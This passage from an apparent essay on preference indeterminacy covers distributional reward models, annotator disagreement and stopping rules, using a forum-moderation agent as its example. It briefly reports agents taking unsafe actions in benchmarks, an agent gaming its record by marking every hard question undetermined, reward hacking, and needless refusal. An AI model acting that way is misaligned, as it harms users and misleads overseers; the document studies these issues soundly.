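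They then tried to use the distributions to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. For each prompt, they compared the scores of a safe response and a harmful one. The cautious versions scored each response by its 0.01-quantile, the value that only 1 percent of its distribution falls below.

| Model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Harmful response scored higher |
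|---|---|---|
| Standard, only helpfulness data | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Standard, only harmlessness data | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Standard, both | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| Mean-and-variance, both | 68.4% | 30.5% |
| Mean-and-variance, both, cautious | 66.4% | 20.3% |
| Categorical, both | 66.2% | 32.1% |
| Categorical, both, cautious | 66.2% | 13.4% |

Suppose a safe refusal has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful but informative response has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful response scores higher on average, but its 0.01-quantile is about −2.0, compared with −0.2 for the refusal, so the cautious rule selects the refusal.

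Without the cautious rule, both distributional models did worse than the standard one. With it, the categorical model gave the harmful response the higher score about half as often as the standard model did, but lost two percentage points of accuracy. The standard model trained only on harmlessness data scored the harmful response higher much less often than either, but it was useless for judging helpfulness.

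Caution wouldn't necessarily have helped the low-income students. If we score leaving out the grant information as 0 for everyone, the low end for showing it is −1, so the cautious rule leaves it out. But we could equally give low-income students a score of 0 when they see the information and −10 when they don't. Nobody's comparisons would change, but the low end would now be −10 for leaving it out and −1 for showing it, so the rule would show it. We can't use people's comparisons to choose between these two ways of scoring, because they show only which option is better for each person.

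*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a later method that lowers an action's score when annotators disagree about it or when several trained models disagree about its value. The method assumes that these two kinds of disagreement limit how wrong the reward can be, but this assumption fails if the annotators and models all make the same mistake.

### Why annotators prefer different responses

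Siththaranjan and colleagues already knew the one hidden variable in their main experiment. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied disagreements that no one had designed. They used two datasets whose prompts came mostly from real users. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, and four annotators compared each pair directly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each response from 1 to 5.

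A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all their preferences were slight. 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who thought it was significantly better. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who used it would have underestimated how often people disagree.

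The researchers read samples of divided pairs and sorted the likely reasons into ten categories. A pair could have several.

| Likely reason for the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt can mean several things | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Claims of inability | 4% | 4% |
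| One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt was an instruction to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. In one response, the chatbot described itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it displayed a command line and waited for input. An annotator could reasonably prefer either response.

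The last category covers false statements and other faults in the responses, which some annotators overlook or mind less than others. Xu and colleagues apparently used this category to arrive at their figure of less than a quarter for pure annotation error. But none of the ten categories covers an annotator who misread a response or pressed the wrong button. The annotators also weren't asked for their reasons, so a mistake on a pair that differed in length could easily have ended up under "length". The study gives good evidence that sensible reasons to disagree are common, but it can't establish how many of the disagreements were due to carelessness.

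Most of these reasons also differ from vagueness. If one person wants a short answer and another wants a long one, each can be right about what suits them. The chatbot can ask what this user wants, or learn it from earlier conversations.

### Scores that stay decisive when people are divided

Zhang and colleagues then trained standard reward models and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The gap between the two scores was about as large when people were divided as when they agreed, even after training on every annotator's answer. Ideally, it would be small when people are divided. On MultiPref, a model that learned from majority labels gave its preferred response an average 79 percent chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and still gave it 66 percent when most annotators had called the pair a tie.

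A language model acting as a judge had the same problem. It named a winner for 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs that divided annotators and for 73 percent of the pairs with high agreement.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models could identify divided pairs. They measured the probability that a method would rank a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen high-agreement pair. Random guessing would give 0.5.

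| Model | Finds divided pairs, MultiPref | Finds divided pairs, HelpSteer2 | Picks the preferred response, MultiPref | Picks the preferred response, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all answers | 0.44 | 0.49 | 65% | 68% |
| Mean-and-variance, 2023 loss | 0.55 | 0.57 | 53% | 57% |
| Mean-and-variance, new loss | 0.62 | 0.58 | 66% | 68% |
| Distribution over ratings | – | 0.65 | – | 66% |

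With the 2023 loss, the mean-and-variance model was better than chance at finding disagreement, but only slightly better than chance at choosing the preferred response on MultiPref. The new loss corrects this by using more of the information in the annotators' answers. It distinguishes ties, slight preferences and significant preferences, and compares the predicted share of each with the actual share.

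The new loss also drops the assumption that a person's opinions of two responses are independent. This matters when the responses are similar, like the two versions of the roofing reply. Suppose a model predicts ratings of how abusive each version is, with a mean of 0 for the milder one, 0.5 for the harsher one, and a standard deviation of 2 for both. If the ratings are independent, the model gives only a 57 percent chance that a given person finds the harsher reply more abusive, even though everyone may agree that it is. With a correlation of 0.95, the chance rises to 79 percent. But Zhang and colleagues use the correlation only in training. An agent that stores a separate distribution for each reply can still lose the connection between replies that Fine's theory was designed to preserve.

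The best score for finding divided pairs, 0.65, means that the model ranks the wrong pair as more contested about a third of the time. That is too unreliable for marking a case undetermined, but it can still help an agent decide which cases to look at first. Zhang and colleagues used predicted disagreement in a similar way to choose which prompts to examine in WildBench, a benchmark of prompts from real users. They measured how divisive a response was by multiplying its predicted probabilities of getting the lowest and the highest rating, then examined the 50 prompts whose responses were most divisive on average. In 21 cases, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and in eight the prompt was underspecified. They didn't examine a random sample for comparison, so we can't tell how much the ranking helped.

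More recent models can represent more complicated distributions. A model by Wang and colleagues starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a possible reward, much as some image generators turn noise into a picture. Running the model many times produces a distribution that can have any number of peaks. They report that the distributions have more distinct peaks when human annotators disagree more.

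But two peaks don't prove that there are two camps. When Wang and colleagues train on comparisons alone, they have no real ratings, so they assign the preferred response a target of 0.5 and the rejected response a target of −0.5. If similar responses win some comparisons and lose others, their targets form two clusters, whether the annotators have conflicting values or are careless.

### What a wide distribution shows

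Siththaranjan and colleagues deliberately define hidden context broadly enough to include random errors. A wide distribution may therefore come from different people, mixed goals, missing facts or plain noise, and we can't identify the source from the width alone. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some answers may not express any preference at all. If annotators have never thought about a question and pick an answer only because the form requires one, a model can learn a wide distribution of utilities that none of them has. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that some disagreement is only noise, even on a subjective task.

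The question format can also affect where people disagree. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs of chatbot responses twice, once by rating each response and once by comparing the two. Two people judged each pair. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the cases with large disagreements were mostly different (an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1).

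Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few cases are ambiguous in every format. But chance alone would produce an overlap of roughly 0.10 to 0.15, and with only two annotators per case, repeating the same format might also have produced a low overlap, which they didn't test. Their results do show that an agent should check whether people still disagree under another question format before it attributes the disagreement to the case itself.

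Conversely, a narrow distribution doesn't prove that a question has a determinate answer. Kraus and Kroll describe a project that developed detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The coders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A reward model trained on those labels would presumably produce narrow distributions for both programmes, although few viewers would accept the classification.

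So a wide distribution is a reason to investigate. Suppose the agent's reward model gives wide distributions to sarcastic replies about members' work, including replies that nobody has judged. The agent can show a few to a full panel and ask about reasons, context and acceptable answers. It can also add a suspected cause to the model's inputs and see whether the distributions narrow. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' experiment, separating the helpful and harmless comparisons raised r² from 0.53 to 0.89 and 0.77, so the unrecorded goal probably explained much of the spread.

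If annotators seem to disagree because of who they are, the agent can train a model that predicts different preferences for different people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews several such models and raises the question of whether the system should serve the average person, particular groups or each individual. Better predictions can't settle that choice. They also can't show that the remaining disagreement is due to indeterminacy, because some of it may come from noise or from a cause that nobody has thought to record.

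## When an agent should stop asking

Someone can always suggest another possible cause for a disagreement, so an agent needs a rule for when to stop looking. People who run annotation projects have such rules because they pay for every answer.

### How annotation projects stop

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, studied what image generators do with words that have several unrelated meanings. A generator that receives only the word "palm" may put a tree and a hand in the same picture. Annotators looked at 104,450 generated images and ticked every meaning they saw. Three people labeled each image at first. If fewer than 70 percent of them gave the same answer, the researchers asked more people, up to nine in total, and with eight or nine answers they required only 60 percent agreement. They collected 438,667 answers, or about 4.2 per image, less than half as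 many as if nine people had labeled every image. The remaining 9,496 images (9 percent) had no agreed answer, and the researchers marked them "not aggregated".

The question of which meanings these images show may still have a determinate answer. Answers counted as the same only if they contained exactly the same meanings, so annotators could agree that a picture mixed several senses of "pot" and still be counted as disagreeing because they named different ones. Other images might have stayed hard to interpret even if annotators had looked more carefully. One showed a cat-like animal emerging from the bark of a tree, which some people might connect with barking.

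The images that did get a label may not be settled either. Suppose everyone answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a fair coin, and the project adds people one at a time. The first three answers match 25 percent of the time, and the fourth makes the count three to one another 37.5 percent of the time. Either result is enough for a label. With up to nine people, the question gets a label 86 percent of the time. Because the rule checks for agreement after every answer and stops when it finds it, most evenly divided cases get a label by chance. An agent that looked for undetermined cases only among the unlabeled images would miss them.

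In *AURA-EVAL*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) relied on people's judgement instead of a threshold. Their benchmark tests whether AI agents notice risks and respond to them safely. To check their automatic judges, they had three people label each of 251 samples of agents' thoughts and actions. They dropped eight samples, four because the scenario contained no clear request from the user and four because the thought or action fitted several labels. In 11 of the samples they kept, all three annotators had chosen different labels. Reviewers gave these a final label and stored it separately from the original answers. So even complete disagreement wasn't enough to exclude a sample unless someone also judged that more than one label was defensible.

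*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) takes a third approach, which is to pass the difficult cases on. It estimates the risk that each image's label is wrong and counts an image as finished when that risk is low enough. Finishing every image could take very long because a few confuse the annotators, so the project stops when the number of finished images hasn't reached a new high for five rounds. It allows at most three answers per image and suggests sending the unfinished images to experts.

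### When extra answers didn't help

*Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling*, by Räbiger, Gezici and colleagues, tested whether more answers to disputed cases are worth buying. Annotators labelled tweets about the first 2016 debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. A tweet counted as disputed if no label received more than half the votes. The researchers collected eight votes on each of 1,000 tweets, and the disputed share fell from 33 percent after four votes to 28 percent after eight.

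Even this small improvement may not mean that anything was resolved. If everyone tossed a coin between two labels, four votes would split evenly 37.5 percent of the time and eight votes only 27 percent. Going from four votes to eight would therefore lower the disputed share by about ten points without anyone agreeing more.

The researchers then trained a program to predict the sentiment of tweets, using labels based on the first four, five, six, seven or eight votes. Its scores stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. But the test included only tweets that were disputed at every stage or at none, so it left out the disputes that extra votes had settled. It also contained only 87 disputed tweets. The result suggests that more votes don't help with disputes that persist despite them, but it doesn't show that more votes don't help with disputes in general.

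Two of the researchers also read all 3,500 tweets in the study and looked for reasons people might disagree, such as mixed sentiment, missing background knowledge or sarcasm. They found no such reason in 327 of the 1,106 disputed tweets, but found one in 295 of the 2,394 undisputed tweets. If they were right, an agent that marked every disputed tweet as undetermined would have been wrong about at least 327 of them, or about 30 percent. Where background knowledge was missing, more votes wouldn't have supplied it. Räbiger and colleagues suggest that some tweets need a new label, such as "controversial".

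### What another answer is worth

Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, define a stopping rule as an algorithm that takes the answers so far and either outputs an answer or asks one more person. Neither option lets it report that the question is undetermined. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) treats the choice as a statistical test between two hypotheses, with a limit such as ten answers per case. When the test reaches the limit, it has to pick one of the two hypotheses.

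Rules like these require the most answers for the questions that divide people most evenly. For a simple rule in *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (2013), the bound on the expected number of answers grows roughly with 1/ε², where ε is the gap between the shares of the two most popular answers. A 90–10 split has a gap of 0.8 and a 55–45 split a gap of 0.1, so the second may need about 64 times as many answers. A 50.5–49.5 split may need about 100 times more than that. Collecting them would only show which answer is slightly more popular.

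A better rule is to stop when the expected gain from another answer doesn't justify the time, effort or money needed to get it. To estimate that gain, the agent first finds the best action on its current evidence. It then works out how much each possible answer would improve its choice of action, and weights each improvement by the probability of that answer. If no possible answer would change its action, asking has no value for this decision, however uncertain the agent still is.

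*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing among four image-recognition models. The method stops requesting labels when the remaining budget can't change which model wins. It reached 59.35 percent accuracy with 140 labels, while a rule that stopped only at high confidence reached 59.39 percent with 393. Five more labels after the stop brought no gain on average.

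The agent can use the same test to end the poll about the roofing reply. If the forum removes a comment only when at least 17 of 25 people call it abusive, the agent can stop after 11 yes and 9 no answers, because five more yes answers would bring the total to only 16.

Ke, Wang and colleagues paid about 8 cents per label in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), or $4,078 for seven datasets, each with 1,500 cases and five labels per case. Asking also delays the agent and uses up a chance to ask about something else. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites Dorner and Hardt's finding that, under certain assumptions about binary comparisons, a large enough budget is better spent on labels for new cases than on repeated labels for old ones. The right number of answers also depends on the agent's aim. Kohli found that identifying which cases divide people takes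 more answers than matching their vote shares.

The gain from asking for another answer depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kang and Mussmann calculate this from the vote margin, but they also have a version for measurements. If doctors diagnose hypertension at a blood pressure of 130, the harm of misclassifying a patient is the distance from 130. A patient at 131 loses little by being treated like one at 129. On their account, when the harm is near zero, both actions do about equally well, so another answer would help very little.

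This reasoning is less convincing for votes. An even split may mean that nobody minds much, or that both halves of the forum mind a great deal. As with the financial-aid information, the votes don't show how much is at stake, so an agent should estimate that separately.

### The roofing reply in numbers

Suppose the agent has three hypotheses about the roofing reply. If the reply is abusive, 90 percent of people will say it is. If it isn't abusive, 10 percent will. If the case is undetermined, 50 percent will. Before asking anyone, the agent gives these hypotheses probabilities of 45, 45 and 10 percent.

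After three yes answers and two no answers, each hypothesis gets a weight equal to its starting probability times the probability of those answers:

- Abusive: 0.45 × 0.9³ × 0.1² ≈ 0.0033
- Not abusive: 0.45 × 0.1³ × 0.9² ≈ 0.0004
- Undetermined: 0.10 × 0.5³ × 0.5² ≈ 0.0031

Dividing each weight by their total gives the new probabilities.

| | Before asking | After 3 yes, 2 no | After 11 yes, 9 no |
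|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 45% | 48% | 0.15% |
| Not abusive | 45% | 5% | 0.002% |
| Undetermined | 10% | 46% | 99.85% |

With five answers, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the agent had begun by giving "undetermined" 30 percent, it would now give it 77 percent. With 20 answers, the starting probabilities matter much less, and even one of one in 1,000 would have risen to 86 percent.

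Suppose that wrongly deleting or keeping a comment costs the forum $10, that neither deleting nor keeping is a mistake if the case is undetermined, and that each answer costs 8 cents. After three yes and two no answers, the agent would delete the reply. One more answer is worth nothing, because even a "no" would only make the two definite verdicts equally likely. But if the next two answers were both "no", the agent would keep the reply. The chance that this change corrects a mistake is 0.054 × 0.9², and the chance that it introduces one is 0.485 × 0.1². The difference is about 3.9 percentage points, so two more answers are worth 39 cents and cost 16. The agent should therefore continue, although an agent that looked only one answer ahead would stop.

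The agent should stop asking after eleven yes and nine no answers. Under this model, there is a 0.002 percent chance that deleting the reply is a mistake, so even certainty would be worth less than a tenth of a cent.

The model's probability of 99.85 percent that the reply is undetermined is too high, because the model omits questions with a correct answer that people can barely detect. Suppose that 55 percent of people find the correct answer in a hard case, and that the agent divides its original 10 percent equally between "undetermined" and "hard". A count of eleven to nine has a probability of 16 percent if the case is undetermined, 18 percent if it is hard and the reply is abusive, and 12 percent if it is hard and the reply isn't abusive. After 20 answers, the probability is 52 percent that the case is undetermined and 48 percent that it is hard.

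So the count fits both explanations about equally well, and the earlier figure was 99.85 percent mainly because the calculation included too few alternatives. The agent would need roughly 600 answers to distinguish a true share of 55 percent from one of 50 percent with odds of 20 to 1. Even then, it would know only the share, and a vague concept could produce 55 percent as easily as a hard question could.

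The agent should still stop. There is now a 19 percent probability that the reply is harmless and merely hard to judge, so knowing the truth would be worth about $1.92. Another 24 answers would cost that much, but their expected gain is only about 50 cents. A hundred answers would cost $8 for an expected gain of about $1.20. If a mistake cost $100 instead of $10, either purchase would be worthwhile, so an agent with the same count of answers may be right to stop on one forum and continue on another where mistakes cost more.

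A different source of evidence may be much more useful. One answer from an experienced moderator who judges such cases correctly 80 percent of the time would be worth about 96 cents, as much as roughly 70 more answers from the crowd. The count therefore justifies ending this poll, but not concluding that the case is undetermined.

### Ask again, ask something else, or mark the case

When the agent considers whether to continue, it has three options.

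| What the agent has found | What it should do |
|---|---|
| There are few answers, and a plausible run of new ones would change its action | Ask the same question again |
| Annotators lack a fact, have different groups in mind or assume different purposes | Ask a different question |
| People who know the same facts and read the question the same way still find both verdicts reasonable | Mark the case undetermined |

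For the roofing reply, the different question could be about context, such as whether the two men know each other. It could be about a group, such as whether most new members would take the reply as abuse. A survey could answer that even if "abusive" has no exact boundary. Or it could be about the goal, which is to decide what a moderator should do. People who disagree about the label may agree that the moderator should leave the reply up and send its writer a friendly warning.

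The agent should usually ask the cheapest useful question first. Reading the rest of the thread costs almost nothing and might lead all 20 people to the same answer. If the agent pays for 20 answers before reading the thread, it wastes most of the money.

Ke and colleagues clarify the guidelines before they collect the full set of labels. All ten annotators first label about 50 cases from a dataset and say what confused them. The organisers answer their questions and revise the guidelines, then have five people independently label each of the 1,500 cases. Final agreement ranged from 39 to 84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is full agreement. The lowest figure came from a yes-or-no style task about the privacy of medical information and the highest from a task with 31 labels, so the number of options can't explain the difference.

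Ke and colleagues conclude that the remaining disagreement reflects genuine difficulty rather than inconsistent readings of the rules. This is a little optimistic, since 50 cases can't reveal every confusion that the other 1,450 might cause. But the order of the steps is sensible, and the pilot needs only 500 answers, compared with 7,500 for the full dataset.

An agent built on a language model may have trouble telling the three situations apart. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) distinguishes problems that lack an answer because information is missing from problems that lack one because no solution exists. For example, if three voters' preferences form a cycle, no option beats every other in a majority vote, and asking the voters again won't produce one that does. The paper reports that leading models systematically failed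 to distinguish problems with a determined answer from those without one. So it seems unwise to let the model decide which situation applies without the kinds of evidence in the table.

### What the mark commits the agent to

If nobody uses a mark such as "not aggregated", it only labels discarded data. The study of "palm" and "pot" apparently included its "not aggregated" images in the main results anyway, because its formula counts all 50 images for every word and uses the most frequent answer.

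An agent that marks a question as indeterminate should first record why. For the roofing reply, it might record that eleven people said yes and nine said no after reading the full thread, that most of them accepted both answers, and that they disagreed about whether mocking someone's work is abuse. The agent should also record what would reopen the question, such as a new forum rule about ridicule or evidence that the writer has followed the roofer from thread to thread.

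The agent can then act wherever the rival extrapolations agree. Its three rules, about hostile words, intention and hurt, give different answers on whether the label "abusive" applies. But under all three, banning the writer for life would be excessive, and the agent would have to remove a follow-up that threatened the roofer. It can reach both conclusions without settling what "abusive" means.

Similarly, decision theorists hold that if action A is better than action B in every possible state of the world, we can choose A without knowing which state is actual. The choice becomes difficult when A is better in one state and B is better in another. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that decision theory assumes the decision maker can list all the possible states, and has no way to deal with possibilities that nobody has thought of. The warning applies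 here too, because even if the agent's three rules agree, a fourth rule that it hasn't listed might differ.

When the rules disagree about what to do, the agent should prefer actions it can undo. It could hide the reply behind a notice that readers can click to remove, and ask the moderators to choose. If this costs the forum $1 whatever the truth is, it is better than deletion, which has an expected loss of $1.92 in the example above.

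The philosopher J. Robert G. Williams would question this kind of compromise. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), he argues that when it is indeterminate which outcome an action will have, a rational agent resolves the indeterminacy arbitrarily and acts on the result. That choice constrains the agent's later ones. If the agent settles on "abusive", it should delete the reply, and if it settles on "not abusive", it should keep it. Hiding the reply is not the best action in either case.

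The agent may hedge anyway for two reasons. First, it isn't sure that the case is indeterminate. In the example, it gave a 48 percent chance that a correct answer exists but is hard for people to detect, and hedging is a normal response to that kind of uncertainty. Second, Williams's main example concerns someone who acts in his own interest when it is indeterminate whether he will survive. A person may resolve such a question arbitrarily for himself, but an agent that did so for a forum would be making the members' rules without asking them.

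His requirement of consistency over time is more useful here. Once the moderators have decided that ridicule of someone's work is allowed, the agent should apply that decision to the next sarcastic comment about a member's kitchen. Otherwise, it might keep a harsh reply on Monday, delete a milder one on Tuesday, and justify both decisions by saying that the question had no determinate answer.

New facts and new rules are good reasons for the agent to reopen the question, but a new poll with a clearer majority may not be. Suppose people remain evenly divided, and the agent polls 20 new people every month and reopens the question if at least 15 give the same answer. It has a 4 percent chance of seeing such a majority in any one month, and a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one within a year.

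### Paralysis

An agent that stops at every borderline comment won't be much use, because many comments are borderline in some respect. The mark doesn't require it to stop, since it can still act where its rules agree. But current systems may not behave this way. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty that an agent can leave unresolved from obstacles that it must resolve before it acts. In matched pairs of problems, language models could recognise when they had to intervene, but they also intervened when they already had enough information to act. Telling them explicitly what a response had to contain made many more of their responses fully correct, although the improvement varied between models.

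In Shang and colleagues' experiments, agents failed more often by acting when they should have stopped than by refusing when they could have acted safely. The experiments compared scenarios in which the agent could safely do what the user asked with scenarios in which it couldn't. When a safe way existed, frontier models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely refused, and they acted unsafely in 5 to 7 percent of cases. When no safe way existed, they acted unsafely in 27 to 40 percent. An agent that never marks anything undetermined would avoid paralysis, but it might delete things without good reason. Testing an agent on matched pairs of safe and unsafe scenarios is a good way to detect both needless refusal and unsafe action.

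A related worry is that the line between deciding and suspending judgement is arbitrary. *Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) discusses agents that assign each option a range of expected values and suspend judgement if the ranges overlap. It reports Lopes's objection that this is no more defensible than suspending judgement whenever the options' possible outcomes overlap. The width of the ranges, and so whether they overlap, depends on how much risk of error the agent tolerates.

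The paper proposes starting with wide ranges and narrowing them, accepting a little more risk each time, until one option wins or the risk reaches a fixed limit. If no option has won by then, the agent needs more evidence or has to suspend judgement. An agent on the forum could similarly set aside the least plausible ways of drawing the line for "abusive", one at a time. It should stop before it sets aside one that a substantial number of careful members defend. The forum still has to choose the limit, but it can do so in advance and apply the limit to everyone.

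### A veto for every dissenter

If a comment is marked undetermined whenever a panel of 20 is not unanimous, random slips will cause most clear cases to be marked that way, as the earlier calculation showed. People may also dissent on purpose. If undetermined comments always stay up, anyone who wants to keep a comment up has a reason to create a dispute, just as annotators could gain influence over a reward model by misreporting their preferences.

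The agent can reduce this problem by checking whether the majority also considers the other answer reasonable. Suppose 19 of 20 people call a comment abusive. If all 19 consider "not abusive" unreasonable, one dissenter shouldn't be enough for the agent to mark the question as indeterminate. If 12 of them consider it reasonable, the case for indeterminacy doesn't depend on the dissenter. An organised group of nine could still produce an eleven-to-nine split, but it couldn't control which answers the other eleven consider reasonable.

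The drawback is that someone with a well-considered view that nobody else shares won't get a case marked, even if that person is the only panel member who has been the target of such comments. The agent should keep the dissent and its reasons on file, so that someone can check later whether the panel was badly chosen.

It also helps if marking a comment as undetermined doesn't favour either side. If the comment is put behind a notice and sent to the moderators, people who want it deleted and people who want it kept have less to gain from faking a dispute.

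### An excuse to avoid hard questions

An agent can make its record look better by calling every difficult question undetermined. If a wrong verdict costs $10 and marking a question undetermined costs nothing, the agent should mark every question on which it has any chance of being wrong. The forum can correct this by charging $1 per mark, so that the agent gains from marking only if its best verdict has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong.

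The forum can also mix in hard questions with known answers. For questions about intention, these could be comments whose writers later explained what they meant. If the agent marks many of these as undetermined, it is giving up too early. In the tweet study, the researchers saw nothing difficult in almost a third of the disputed tweets, so a rule based on counts alone would probably fail this test.

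Before the agent gives up on an important question, it can ask people to discuss it, since discussion sometimes resolves splits that voting leaves open. But even an important question can have no determinate answer, and repeatedly trying to force one would then only reward whoever argues longest. The agent should record the questions it has asked so that a critic can point to one it missed.

### When doing nothing is also a decision

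Sometimes waiting has the same effect as one of the disputed verdicts. While the moderators consider the roofing reply, it is either visible or hidden. If discussions on the forum last two days and the moderators take three to decide, leaving the reply up until then amounts to keeping it.

Shang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to shut down a computer at midnight. A video-editing program is still running, and the user may lose unsaved work. In one version, the computer shuts down automatically, with no prompt to cancel it. The agent notices the danger and tells the user to save the work, but it doesn't stop the shutdown. The judges rated this unsafe. Asking the user was reasonable, but the agent also had to prevent the damage while it waited for an answer.

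Whenever an agent marks a case, it should say what will happen in the meantime and who will be worse off as a result. If postponing the shutdown would do little harm and lost work can't be recovered, the agent should postpone it. For the roofing reply, it should compare the roofer's embarrassment with the replier's annoyance at having a possibly harmless joke hidden, and set a date by which someone must decide.

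Some decisions, like the New York court's ruling on whale oil, don't allow a temporary compromise, so someone with authority has to draw a line by a written rule, a vote or even a lottery. The agent can then carry out the decision but keep the question marked as indeterminate, with a note that the decision-maker chose this line and that the meaning of the word didn't require it.
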